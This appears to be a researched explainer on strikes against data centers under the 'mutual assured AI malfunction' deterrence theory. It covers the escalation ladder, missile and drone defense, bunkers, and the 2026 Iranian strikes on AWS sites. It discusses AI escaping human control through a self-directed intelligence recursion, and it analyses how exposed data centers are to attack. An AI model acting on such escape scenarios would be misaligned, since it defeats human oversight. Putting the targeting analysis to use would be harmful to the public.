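# Military strikes on data centers in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM)

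## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and where do military strikes stand in it?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. It describes a situation in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the name, which is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The paper uses "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, from hidden tampering with software to bombing.

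*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses bombing data centers only in a few sentences, one rung in a diagram, and a remark that it will probably not be needed, but much of the paper's argument depends on it.

### Superintelligence and the buildings it would need

Developers train an advanced AI model by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the model as they go. The result is a set of numbers, the model weights, which anyone who holds them can copy and store like any other file. The chips provide the computing power, usually called compute, and developers install them by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, puts the cost of the hardware behind a leading project at billions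 of dollars. So a project that consists mostly of software and know-how still has a physical part that stays in one place, where a missile can reach it.

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The route to it that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and build their own successors. They imagine ten thousand copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed. Even if this sped research up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A state that started a recursion a few months ahead of its rivals might finish it far ahead.

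### Deterrence, prevention and preemption

Deterring someone means keeping them from an act by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Because deterrence depends on these expectations, a threat works only to the extent that it is credible, meaning that the threatened side believes the other side will carry it out.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the standard example of deterrence. Two states each hold enough well-protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Neither state strikes, because it can't gain by doing so.

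MAIM is named after MAD, but under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before its rival has finished building anything. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM is preemption, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, and complain that critics judge it by the standards of retaliation. The critics have some basis for this, because an op-ed that accompanied the original paper, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, urged the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project would "provoke retaliation". The distinction matters because the harm threatened in retaliation can deter an attacker even if the attack would get it what it wanted, whereas a threat of sabotage is empty unless the sabotage works.

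A preemptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. Governments and lawyers have generally been much more willing to excuse preemptive strikes. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses both words for the same kind of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja defend "preemption" by arguing that powerful states would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But in the same essay they write that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence. A strike at the start of the recursion would then come well before anyone had a weapon to use, which would make it preventive by the ordinary definition.

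The original paper's historical parallels are also preventive. They are Bertrand Russell's proposal to halt the Soviet Union's rise with nuclear strikes and the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also describes the underlying worry as one about disarming preventive strikes, and cites it as an example of the hype around military AI.

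### Why states would disable a rival's project

The argument starts from the advantage a superintelligence could give the state that controls it, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide into two levels. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests, though their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure would be enough for this. A "strategic monopoly" would also make those nuclear weapons ineffective, for example through sensors that locate missile submarines, AI that finds every mobile launcher, or a missile defense that works. The state could also invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

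Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone would be reassured by a rival's promise to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and give the example of Russia listening to American assurances. Nothing would enforce such a promise after the balance of power collapsed.

The rival might also fail to control what it has built. The original paper holds that loss of control would be the likely outcome of recursive self-improvement at full speed, with the best safeguards then available. A superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger every country, including the builder's allies. A state watching from outside therefore faces a threat to its survival whether or not the rival keeps control, and it does not have to decide which is more probable. One reader of Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), the post that launched the paper on the forum LessWrong, saw this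 as a strength of the argument, because a government can follow the reasoning without believing that AI is hard to control, so long as it believes that superintelligence is possible.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotaging a big AI project is easy compared with protecting one. A state that races for a monopoly must therefore assume that others will disable its project before it nears completion, so it has little reason to race. The paper calls MAIM the default because it requires no treaty, only that states recognize the position they are already in. The standoff is meant to last for some years, while states work out inspections and eventually, perhaps, a slow recursion under joint supervision.

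Several of these steps are open to doubt. Hendrycks concedes in the launch post that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction (MAD), which he calls a high bar. If nuclear deterrence would survive a rival's superintelligence, a state might be able to tolerate the danger from a rival that keeps control of its AI, and the case for bombing would be weaker.

The claim that MAIM is the default has also drawn suspicion. A LessWrong reader who otherwise praised the paper objected that it kept presenting as inevitable what its authors also wanted to happen, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes the claim that threats and attacks will in fact stop any state from building superintelligence alone from the claim that governments should help bring such a regime about. Someone could accept the first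 claim and still hate the prospect. In practice the two are linked, because the forecast comes true only if governments believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key states already believe in it, and that there is always a risk that someone has not heard about it.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps, each more severe than the last. Strategists drew up such ladders during the Cold War so that each side could tell how far a crisis had gone and what might come next. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains an example for AI, with five rungs separated by named thresholds.

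| Rung | Threshold below it | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | none | Spying on developers' communications, devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Covert sabotage threshold | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training; making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Overt sabotage threshold | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code |
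| Kinetic strike | Kinetic threshold | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Escalation to broader hostilities | Large-scale attack on many data centers; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Espionage comes at the bottom because states already do it. They also need it for every higher step, to learn whether a rival's project is dangerous at all and what they could disrupt.

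Past the covert sabotage threshold, the attacker starts doing damage and hopes nobody notices. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. AI offers unusually good cover for sabotage because training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a disappointing model may look like bad luck. Stealing model weights is an odd fit at this level, since it leaves the original intact. Theft may even make sabotage less likely, since, as Delaney points out, a state that can keep stealing its rival's models may never fall far enough behind to need an attack.

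At the overt sabotage threshold the secrecy ends. The victim can see that its data center or power supply has failed because someone attacked it, even if it cannot prove who. The kinetic threshold comes next, and the targets on either side of it are the same, data centers and the power plants that feed them. The difference is physical force, with all that follows from it: wreckage, possibly deaths, and a government that has to answer to its own public for an attack on its soil. (The paper recommends building large data centers in remote places, to keep cities out of the crossfire.)

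The next step above a kinetic strike is broader hostilities, in which the attacker targets many data centers at once or threatens things unrelated to AI. The two states then join whatever ladder of conventional and nuclear escalation already exists between them. A kinetic strike is therefore the most severe of the limited attacks on an AI project, but far less severe than the worst of these broader hostilities.

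The paper gives no number at which attacks on "datacenters" become a "large scale attack on many datacenters". One commenter on the launch post said that there are dozens of major data center campuses, owned by several companies. If a project can move its work among them, a strike on one or two may achieve nothing, and a strike large enough to stop the project may already count as broader hostilities.

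Delaney ranks the options differently, from lowest to highest: cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage, the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear detonations to destroy electronics across the continental United States. The original ladder doesn't explicitly include nuclear attacks, which are the two steps above missile strikes here. Delaney's unattributed sabotage also includes physical destruction by hired criminals. On the original ladder, the covert steps all come before the use of force, so an explosion that no government claims has no obvious place. Yet a state that wanted to do the damage without starting a war might find this the most attractive option.

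The escalation ladder is stabilizing only if both sides understand it the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They do not say how rivals would reach that understanding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how countries could communicate their ladders to each other and how an attacker might demonstrate that its strikes would hit only data centers and spare population centers.

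A red line is an act that a state has signaled it will respond to. The proposal's main candidate for a red line that would start escalation is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would clearly be warranted against a huge fleet of AIs engineering their own successors without human help. Ordinary consumer AI services are supposed to be safe from attack, provided that outsiders can tell them apart from such a project, which is partly why the proposal emphasizes inspection so heavily.

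### How far the authors endorse kinetic strikes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed MAIM, gives military strikes only limited support. It says that if milder measures falter, "some leaders may contemplate" attacking data centers by force, on the argument that letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world is worse, but it adds that such attacks are "likely unnecessary". Readers quoted this wording in comments on the launch post, and the revised version of 14 April 2025 keeps it. That version also recommends that states improve their means of cyberattack, expressly so that they can avoid kinetic strikes, because some cyberattacks leave few traces and can severely disrupt a project with little diplomatic fallout. The TIME op-ed mentions only cyberattacks on data centers. By contrast, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members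 would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, a call that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes.

One passage did become more cautious. The summary in the launch post said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while the April version says they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The later wording has a narrower target and replaces the act of sabotage with a threat. However, the April version's abstract still refers to preventive sabotage, and its main text still says that states will act to disable threatening projects.

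These reservations concern the use of kinetic strikes, but the paper relies heavily on the possibility of them elsewhere. Its first piece of evidence that no state could protect a project from maiming is that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly list among the weaknesses of today's projects that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, out of reach of conventional attack. Without the threat of missiles, a well-funded project could protect itself through better computer security. The authors therefore need every state to know that a strike is possible, even though they hope nobody launches one.

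### What the rung does if nobody uses it

If the escalation ladder stopped at overt cyberattacks, a state that wanted to race could disconnect its training network from the outside world, vet its staff, and go ahead. That would be expensive and slow, but governments know how to do this sort of thing. If physical strikes are also possible, the state has to think about burying its data centers or surrounding them with air defenses, which takes far more money and time. Hendrycks and Khoja count this as a benefit even if no attack occurs, since resources spent on protection are not available for research. If the state hardens its project anyway and refuses all talks and inspections, then in their view it has revealed its intentions, and other states can justifiably consider what they call "sober next steps".

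The possibility of military strikes also changes what the lower rungs of the escalation ladder mean. A cyberattack that destroys a week of training is more alarming if the victim takes it as the last warning before missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja describe escalating interventions as a way for a state to show rising discomfort and a willingness to go further. They add that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of failure deters no matter who causes it. That seems right for the risk alone, but a warning does depend on attribution. A victim who blames faulty chips won't know it has been warned, and one who can't identify the sender won't know whom to negotiate with. Covert sabotage is therefore the worst signal, though it is the cheapest kind of maiming attack. A kinetic strike would be among the clearest signals and the most expensive attacks. The original paper also describes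 using the threat as leverage to make rivals accept inspections.

How much MAIM relies on military strikes depends on how well the options lower on the escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks, work. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks advises AI developers to concentrate on security against terrorists and insiders, and treats security against the most capable states as a daunting and much less crucial goal. Delaney lists not pursuing that highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit someone who favors MAIM, because cyberattacks would then work better and states would be less likely to escalate to kinetic strikes. By the same reasoning, each improvement in software defense makes MAIM rely more on kinetic strikes.

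Some readers of the launch post thought the lower rungs of the escalation ladder were already weak. One argued that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that AI-built defenses would soon blunt AI-built attacks. Another doubted that developers could make their security good enough to stop terrorists without eventually making it good enough to stop states. However, in September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja still described security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and the first reader conceded that AI-developed attacks might return the advantage to attackers. If the pessimists about cyberattacks are right, the proposal's claim that military strikes are "likely unnecessary" is doubtful, and deterrence depends on a kind of attack that its authors would rather avoid.

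### What the threat depends on

Delaney reduces MAIM to three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the worried rival, though the roles could be swapped or Russia could take China's place. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China therefore attacks, and the third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months.

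For kinetic strikes, the second premise raises three questions. The first is whether the attacker can hit the target, which depends on where the data centers are, what protects them, and whether the attacker's weapons can reach them. The second is whether a hit would delay the project enough. Destroying a building would matter little if a copy of the model weights survived elsewhere and other chips could take over the work. The third is whether the attacker would dare to strike, which military capability can't settle, since the rival may have nuclear weapons and strong reasons to respond. The third premise adds the question of whether the rival would give way, or would grow angrier, rebuild, disperse its chips and carry on.

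The answers affect one another. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate in return, and the United States has less reason to race openly if it expects that China would attack and that it would then back down itself. A rival will keep building if it doubts that the attacker is willing to strike, however good the missiles are. The attacker, in turn, has little reason to strike if it doubts that its missiles would delay the rival by more than a few weeks.

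## How exposed is a large AI data center, and can it be shielded?

Nobody can hide a leading AI data center. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) locates and measures them using commercially available satellite images, building permits and company announcements. In November 2026 the largest was New Carlisle in Indiana, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis was second with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws around 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

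A government with its own satellites can presumably do better. But photographs don't show what the chips are doing, and a single site may run many jobs at once for different users. An attacker would therefore know where the data centers are long before it knew which of them, if any, was running an intelligence recursion.

Ukrainian drones hit several Russian data centers in October 2026. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations later that month, attributes the vulnerability of data centers in general to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. An average data center covers about 100,000 square feet, and the first plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles. Data centers are usually above ground and can't be moved, whereas bombers can fly away, as American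 B-1s stationed in Britain did in October 2026.

Data centers rely on local power, water and data links, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, who teach at the US Naval War College, point out in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026). Defenders therefore have to protect a larger area than the halls that hold the chips.

Vogt and Kollars also report that 67 percent of new American facilities are going to rural areas, because energy is cheaper there. This fits the MAIM proposal's advice to build far from cities, and it concentrates enormous economic and military value in a handful of places. Most American and Chinese data centers are on their own country's soil, which Vogt and Kollars think protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A maiming attack by one great power on another would be such an attack, so the protection depends on whether the attacker is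 willing to strike the other's territory.

### Ballistic and hypersonic missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues state that above-ground data centers "cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles". Hypersonic weapons and long-range ballistic missiles both travel at more than five times the speed of sound. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then follows an arc that defenders can predict using radar, but a hypersonic weapon can steer on the way, so defenders can't calculate where to intercept it. General Michael Guetlein runs Golden Dome, the American program for a national missile shield. His written testimony to the Senate, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026), lists China's DF-17 and Russia's Avangard among the hypersonic weapons already in service, and notes that all of them can carry conventional warheads.

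The claim is correct for the United States, where most of the sites on Epoch's list are, and even slightly understated. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026) is the transcript of the same hearing, held in April 2026. In it, Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary responsible for space policy, says the country has no defense against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles, and very limited capability against any ballistic missile attack beyond a small one from North Korea. The existing system has 44 interceptors.

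Congress ordered the Pentagon to have a first version of an interceptor for hypersonic weapons working by the end of 2029, but the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* mentions reports that delivery may slip to 2035. In April 2026, the Pentagon put another $475 million into speeding up the work. Even so, the proposal's claim about what is "currently" the case may well remain true into the 2030s.

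Armies do shoot down ballistic missiles, so protection depends on how often they succeed and how long they can keep doing so. *The Missing Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel intercepted 85 percent of Iran's missiles in the twelve-day war of 2025. In the 2026 war, Iran fired about 2,186 ballistic missiles and thousands of drones, and the United States and its partners stopped more than 90 percent of them combined.

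Ukraine has done much worse against Russian missiles. *Iskander*, an analysis by the British defense institute RUSI, counts 939 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles fired up to October 2025, of which Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24 percent. Ukraine usually did worse than that average. It stopped none of these missiles in 273 of the 345 attacks that included them, and many of the interceptions came on just a few nights.

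Estimates of the share of Russian ballistic missiles that Ukraine intercepted in 2026 vary, but all are below one half. The German political foundation KAS gives 37 percent for the first quarter and 17 percent for April. Ukraine's defense ministry claimed 40 percent for June, while *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, puts the rate for the year at 10.2 percent. By autumn the rate had fallen further, to 8 percent for September to November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

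A shortage of interceptors explains much of the gap between Ukraine and the Gulf. KAS links the April drop to a lack of Patriot interceptors after the war with Iran, in which American forces alone reportedly fired 1,200. By June, according to Cicurel, the United States held about a quarter of the newest Patriot missiles that its military plans call for. The US Army has roughly 15 Patriot batteries and eight longer-range THAAD batteries for all its commitments worldwide. Cicurel argues for buying Israeli systems and so has a reason to emphasize American shortages, but Berkowitz and Guetlein told the Senate much the same. China or Russia would also attack with better missiles than Iran's.

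Air defense that protects most of a city can still fail to protect a particular building. Suppose a battery beside a data center has a 90 percent chance of stopping each incoming missile, a generous assumption, and that each attempt is independent. It would stop all of ten missiles only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). At Ukraine's long-run interception rate of 24 percent, it would stop both of two missiles about 6 percent of the time.

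Air defenses could deter some attackers even if they can't stop every missile, because they would force an attacker to fire more missiles. A large salvo is harder to pass off as a limited strike on one AI project, and the country under attack might take it for the start of a general war.

### Cruise missiles and cheap drones

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. It is slower than a ballistic missile, and fighter aircraft can shoot it down. According to KAS, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of Russia's cruise missiles in March 2026. By July Russia was launching more and Ukraine was stopping a smaller share, so cruise missiles struck four times as many locations as in previous months.

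So a country at war, with foreign help, can stop most cruise missiles for a while. The American homeland has no defense against advanced cruise missiles because of what Washington chose to fund. At the April hearing, Senator Deb Fischer, the subcommittee's chairman, said the United States had prepared for a limited attack by a rogue state and had failed to invest in defenses against a broader range of threats.

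Ukraine stops an even larger share of cheap long-range drones, often more than 85 percent by CSIS's count, but Russia sends so many that many still get through. In one week of late November 2026, Ukraine neutralized 91 percent of the ordinary drones but only 77 percent of a newer jet-powered type, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 70 ordinary drones and 255 jet-powered ones got through.

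How well a defense stops drones or ballistic missiles depends heavily on what its owner prepared for. American forces and their Gulf partners found drones harder to stop. Cicurel explains that their radars were set up to detect missiles at high altitude and often missed low-flying drones until they were within striking range. Ukraine has found ballistic missiles harder, probably because it has had years of nightly practice against drones and has never had enough Patriots.

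Cost also favors the attacker. Guetlein told the Senate that using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons is "economically untenable" in the long term. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, jamming and air defense among data centers' possible defenses, but warns that they may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. Distance protects the American interior from most such drones for now, unless someone launches them from nearby, but it does not protect sites in the Gulf.

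### Going underground

If nobody can reliably stop the missiles, a state could put its chips underground, out of their reach. Hendrycks and colleagues judge this close to hopeless. They write that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, adding several years, and that total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site would be difficult, and refitting it for ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. Spies, insiders and hackers could still get in. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else that the builder values.

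The figures on time and money come without a source or a stated site size. There is little independent evidence, and Brookings says only that underground facilities are available but costly. Some of the claims can be roughly checked against published information about ordinary data centers.

A government that believed its survival was at stake could find the several hundred billion dollars given in the proposal. That sum was forbidding when the proposal appeared in early 2025, but it looks less so now, since Brookings quotes projections that the largest cloud companies will together invest more than a trillion dollars by 2027. The sum also includes the chips, so the digging would account for only part of it.

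Delay is a better argument against burying data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. Proportionally, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $5 billion for each year of delay. That explains why no company buries its data centers voluntarily. A state in a race would care more about its position in that race. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate the record grows tenfold in about two years, so a bunker that opened several years late could already be far behind the leading sites.

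This probably overstates the handicap. The builder could install the chips last and buy the newest ones, which do more work per megawatt. Only the power supply, cooling and space have to be fixed years ahead, and these grow more slowly than computing power. The largest site planned for 2028 will have a little over twice the power of the largest today. A state that began with a generous design might remain competitive, though it would have to guess early how large a project it would need.

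Cooling also limits the design. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site like New Carlisle has to get rid of more heat than all of San Diego's electricity use would produce. Rock carries heat away far too slowly for this, so an underground site would have to move the heat to the surface. Hendrycks and Khoja's wording, "cannot easily be placed underground", seems about right, since a bunker might still be possible, though slow and expensive to build. But even a successful bunker would depend on outside power and cooling, so it would protect the chips better than the project's ability to keep running.

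The claim about attack during construction has gained some support since 2025. According to Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine struck a data center in October 2026 that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The two countries were already at war and the site was not a bunker, so this shows only that an unfinished data center can be a target. A bunker would give a rival a stronger reason to strike early, because the chance to do so would disappear once construction finished.

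### What governments and operators are doing

Under pressure from Ukrainian drones, Russia has gone furthest and has put much of the burden of defense on owners. In March 2026, a new law let private guards carry firearms against drones at critical sites. In May, another law allowed the central bank, Sberbank and some other institutions to run their own anti-drone defenses. On 24 August, Vladimir Putin signed a decree letting the state take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its owners fail to protect it or, according to the Associated Press' *Putin issues decree opening door to state control of key sites* (2026), fail to rebuild it after a strike. Meduza's *Putin signs decree allowing state takeover of Russian infrastructure* (2026) reports that the decree covers communications along with energy, industry and transport.

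The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* describes Russian operators strengthening the defenses around their outdoor equipment and expecting much higher capital costs, which customers will eventually pay. Many of the country's 181 data centers are around Moscow and St. Petersburg, in areas increasingly exposed to drones. Elsewhere Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft admitted that many such defenses could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris. Neither these defenses nor the ones at data centers would protect a site from a ballistic missile.

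In the United States, most work on protecting data centers is still at the proposal stage. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority. After Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS called for the US military to shield technology companies' sites around the world, especially data centers, according to IMI's *Tech* (2026). Vogt and Kollars ask commanders to plan for defending data centers in wartime. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) gives priority to geographic dispersion. Dispersion avoids the problem of shielding any single site, but it helps an AI project only if the project can divide its work among several sites.

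The one large missile defense program under way is Golden Dome. Guetlein puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office has estimated up to $831 billion over about 20 years for a full-scale version. Berkowitz told the Senate that it would protect critical infrastructure and defend against "coercive attacks", among others. A limited strike to make a country abandon an AI project is a coercive attack, so Golden Dome would cover MAIM's kinetic strikes even though its planners had other threats in mind.

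Golden Dome would not necessarily put a battery next to a data center. Early plans seen by Defense One (2025) included 11 short-range missile batteries for the entire country. Axios counted nearly 3,000 new data centers under construction or planned across the United States in late 2025. Only a few dozen of these would matter to a superintelligence project, but 11 batteries would not cover even those, and cities and military bases would need them too. A commentary in Defense.info counts more than 300 data centers in three counties of Northern Virginia alone, and says there is no reason to expect attacks on data centers to spare the United States. Funding is also uncertain. About 97 percent of the White House's $17.5 billion request for 2027 depends on a contested budget maneuver, and in August, according to Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general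 warns* (2026), Guetlein publicly asked for help.

Sites abroad are harder to protect because the United States does not control the airspace or the surrounding area. Brookings observes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee the physical safety of the chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put its plan for the Stargate campus under review since the Iranian attacks.

### Would shielding make an attack more likely?

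Hendrycks and colleagues want "formal understandings" that states will not fortify their data centers, and they warn that even rumors of fortification could cause alarm. They compare such understandings to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range missiles. Both were safer if both stayed vulnerable, because a side that could shoot down the other's missiles might feel free to strike first, and the other, fearing this, might strike before the defense was ready.

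A state that worries about its rival's AI project can wait as long as it is confident that it could stop the project later. If the rival starts building underground, that confidence will last only until the facility is protected. The worried state must then attack before that point or live with whatever the rival builds, even if it would have preferred to keep talking. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that others could take for "a drastic escalation".

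Proposing a treaty against hardening is in some tension with the claim that hardening is hopelessly difficult, because nobody would need the treaty if no state could shield a project. The warning about rumors partly resolves this, since a failed attempt could frighten a rival as much as a successful one. But if hardening is becoming affordable, as the investment figures suggest, the treaty matters more and will be harder to get, because each side would be giving up a defense that might work.

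A second problem with the analogy is that it assumes a defense reveals its owner's intentions. Missile defenses in 1972 were mainly meant to protect against the other superpower. The owner of a data center in 2026 has many reasons to want protection that are unrelated to superintelligence, so a rival could not infer a bid for world domination from an anti-drone net. Iran has declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Russia now threatens to take over the property of owners who fail to defend it.

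States will harden data centers, and the Russian government already demands it. A treaty could perhaps allow for this by distinguishing between kinds of protection. Nets, jammers and guns against small drones leave a site vulnerable to a great power's missiles, so they would preserve the standoff that MAIM relies on. Deep burial would protect a site against those missiles too, and a large excavation is hard to hide from the satellites that now find data centers. Air defense is harder to classify, since a Patriot battery bought to stop cruise missiles also stops some ballistic missiles.

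Even a treaty of this sort would not cover Golden Dome, which protects territory rather than particular buildings. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and is unlikely to give up a national missile shield because of a theory about AI. Guetlein has promised a working capability by the summer of 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome will be operational by summer 2028* (2026). Given the state of the interceptors and the budget, Chinese planners may not believe him. If they did, they would face the same pressure to strike early that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent, even if the United States had not fortified any data centers.

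## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Before 2026, there were very few real cases of military strikes on data centers. That year, countries at war attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called Iran's attack in March the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage, so damage to one of their buildings affects every business that depends on it.

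### The Amazon data centers in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026), the strikes damaged the structure of the buildings and interrupted their power supply, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

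In its first notice about the attack, AWS said only that "objects" had struck one building and caused sparks and a fire. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department then shut off the power, including the backup generators, while it fought the fire. A drone can therefore shut down a whole building while destroying only part of it.

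AWS divides each of its 39 regions into at least three availability zones. The zones have separate power and cooling but lie within 100 kilometers of one another, close enough for one to take over another's work almost at once. This protects customers well if a single zone fails. In the UAE, the drones knocked out two of the three zones on the same day, and Bahrain lost one as well. The usual recovery plans failed because they relied on the surviving zones to handle the load, as Christian explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026). Engineers had planned for fires and power cuts, which rarely hit two sites at once, whereas an attacker can do so deliberately.

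Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a taxi and food delivery app, reported disruption. The disruption was mostly local, and Chan contrasts it with earlier software faults at AWS, which had caused outages around the world.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked because Amazon supports the American military. They said they chose the Bahrain site because it ran American military workloads. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the government keeps its more sensitive workloads in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes might have affected some contractors' data. If Gorman is right, the strikes probably harmed Gulf banks more than American forces.

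### From "several hours" to never

AWS badly underestimated the damage at first. On 1 March it expected to reconnect the burning UAE site within "several hours". On 2 March it expected to need at least a day, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from the networking company Alkira to its customers. AWS soon warned of a "prolonged" recovery. By 30 April it expected the work to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB, whose customers in Bahrain could neither run their systems nor move them elsewhere.

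On 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the three UAE zones or only in Bahrain, as Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing equipment, but gave no date for reopening.

The final losses do not match the first reports. In March, AWS attributed the loss of one Bahrain zone to a local power problem. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that in September AWS said the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what its services are designed to withstand. The September list of affected zones, reproduced by the outage tracker StatusGator, also included the UAE zone that had kept running in March. Either the sites suffered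 more damage after 1 March or the first inspections missed a lot of damage. AWS wrote off the data in only one UAE zone, although drones had hit two UAE sites directly. It wrote off the entire Bahrain region, where the March reports had described a near miss.

A maiming attack is meant to delay a rival's project significantly without starting a larger war, so the attacker would have to judge in advance how much damage a strike would do. In the Gulf, the owner of the data centers misjudged the damage for months, even though it had its own engineers on site.

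Most AWS customers had resumed work in other regions by September, using backups or data they could still reach. Others had kept everything in the Gulf, sometimes because data residency rules forbid many government agencies, banks and hospitals there to store their data abroad. Christian describes these organizations as stuck, since they could not legally move to a working data center in another country.

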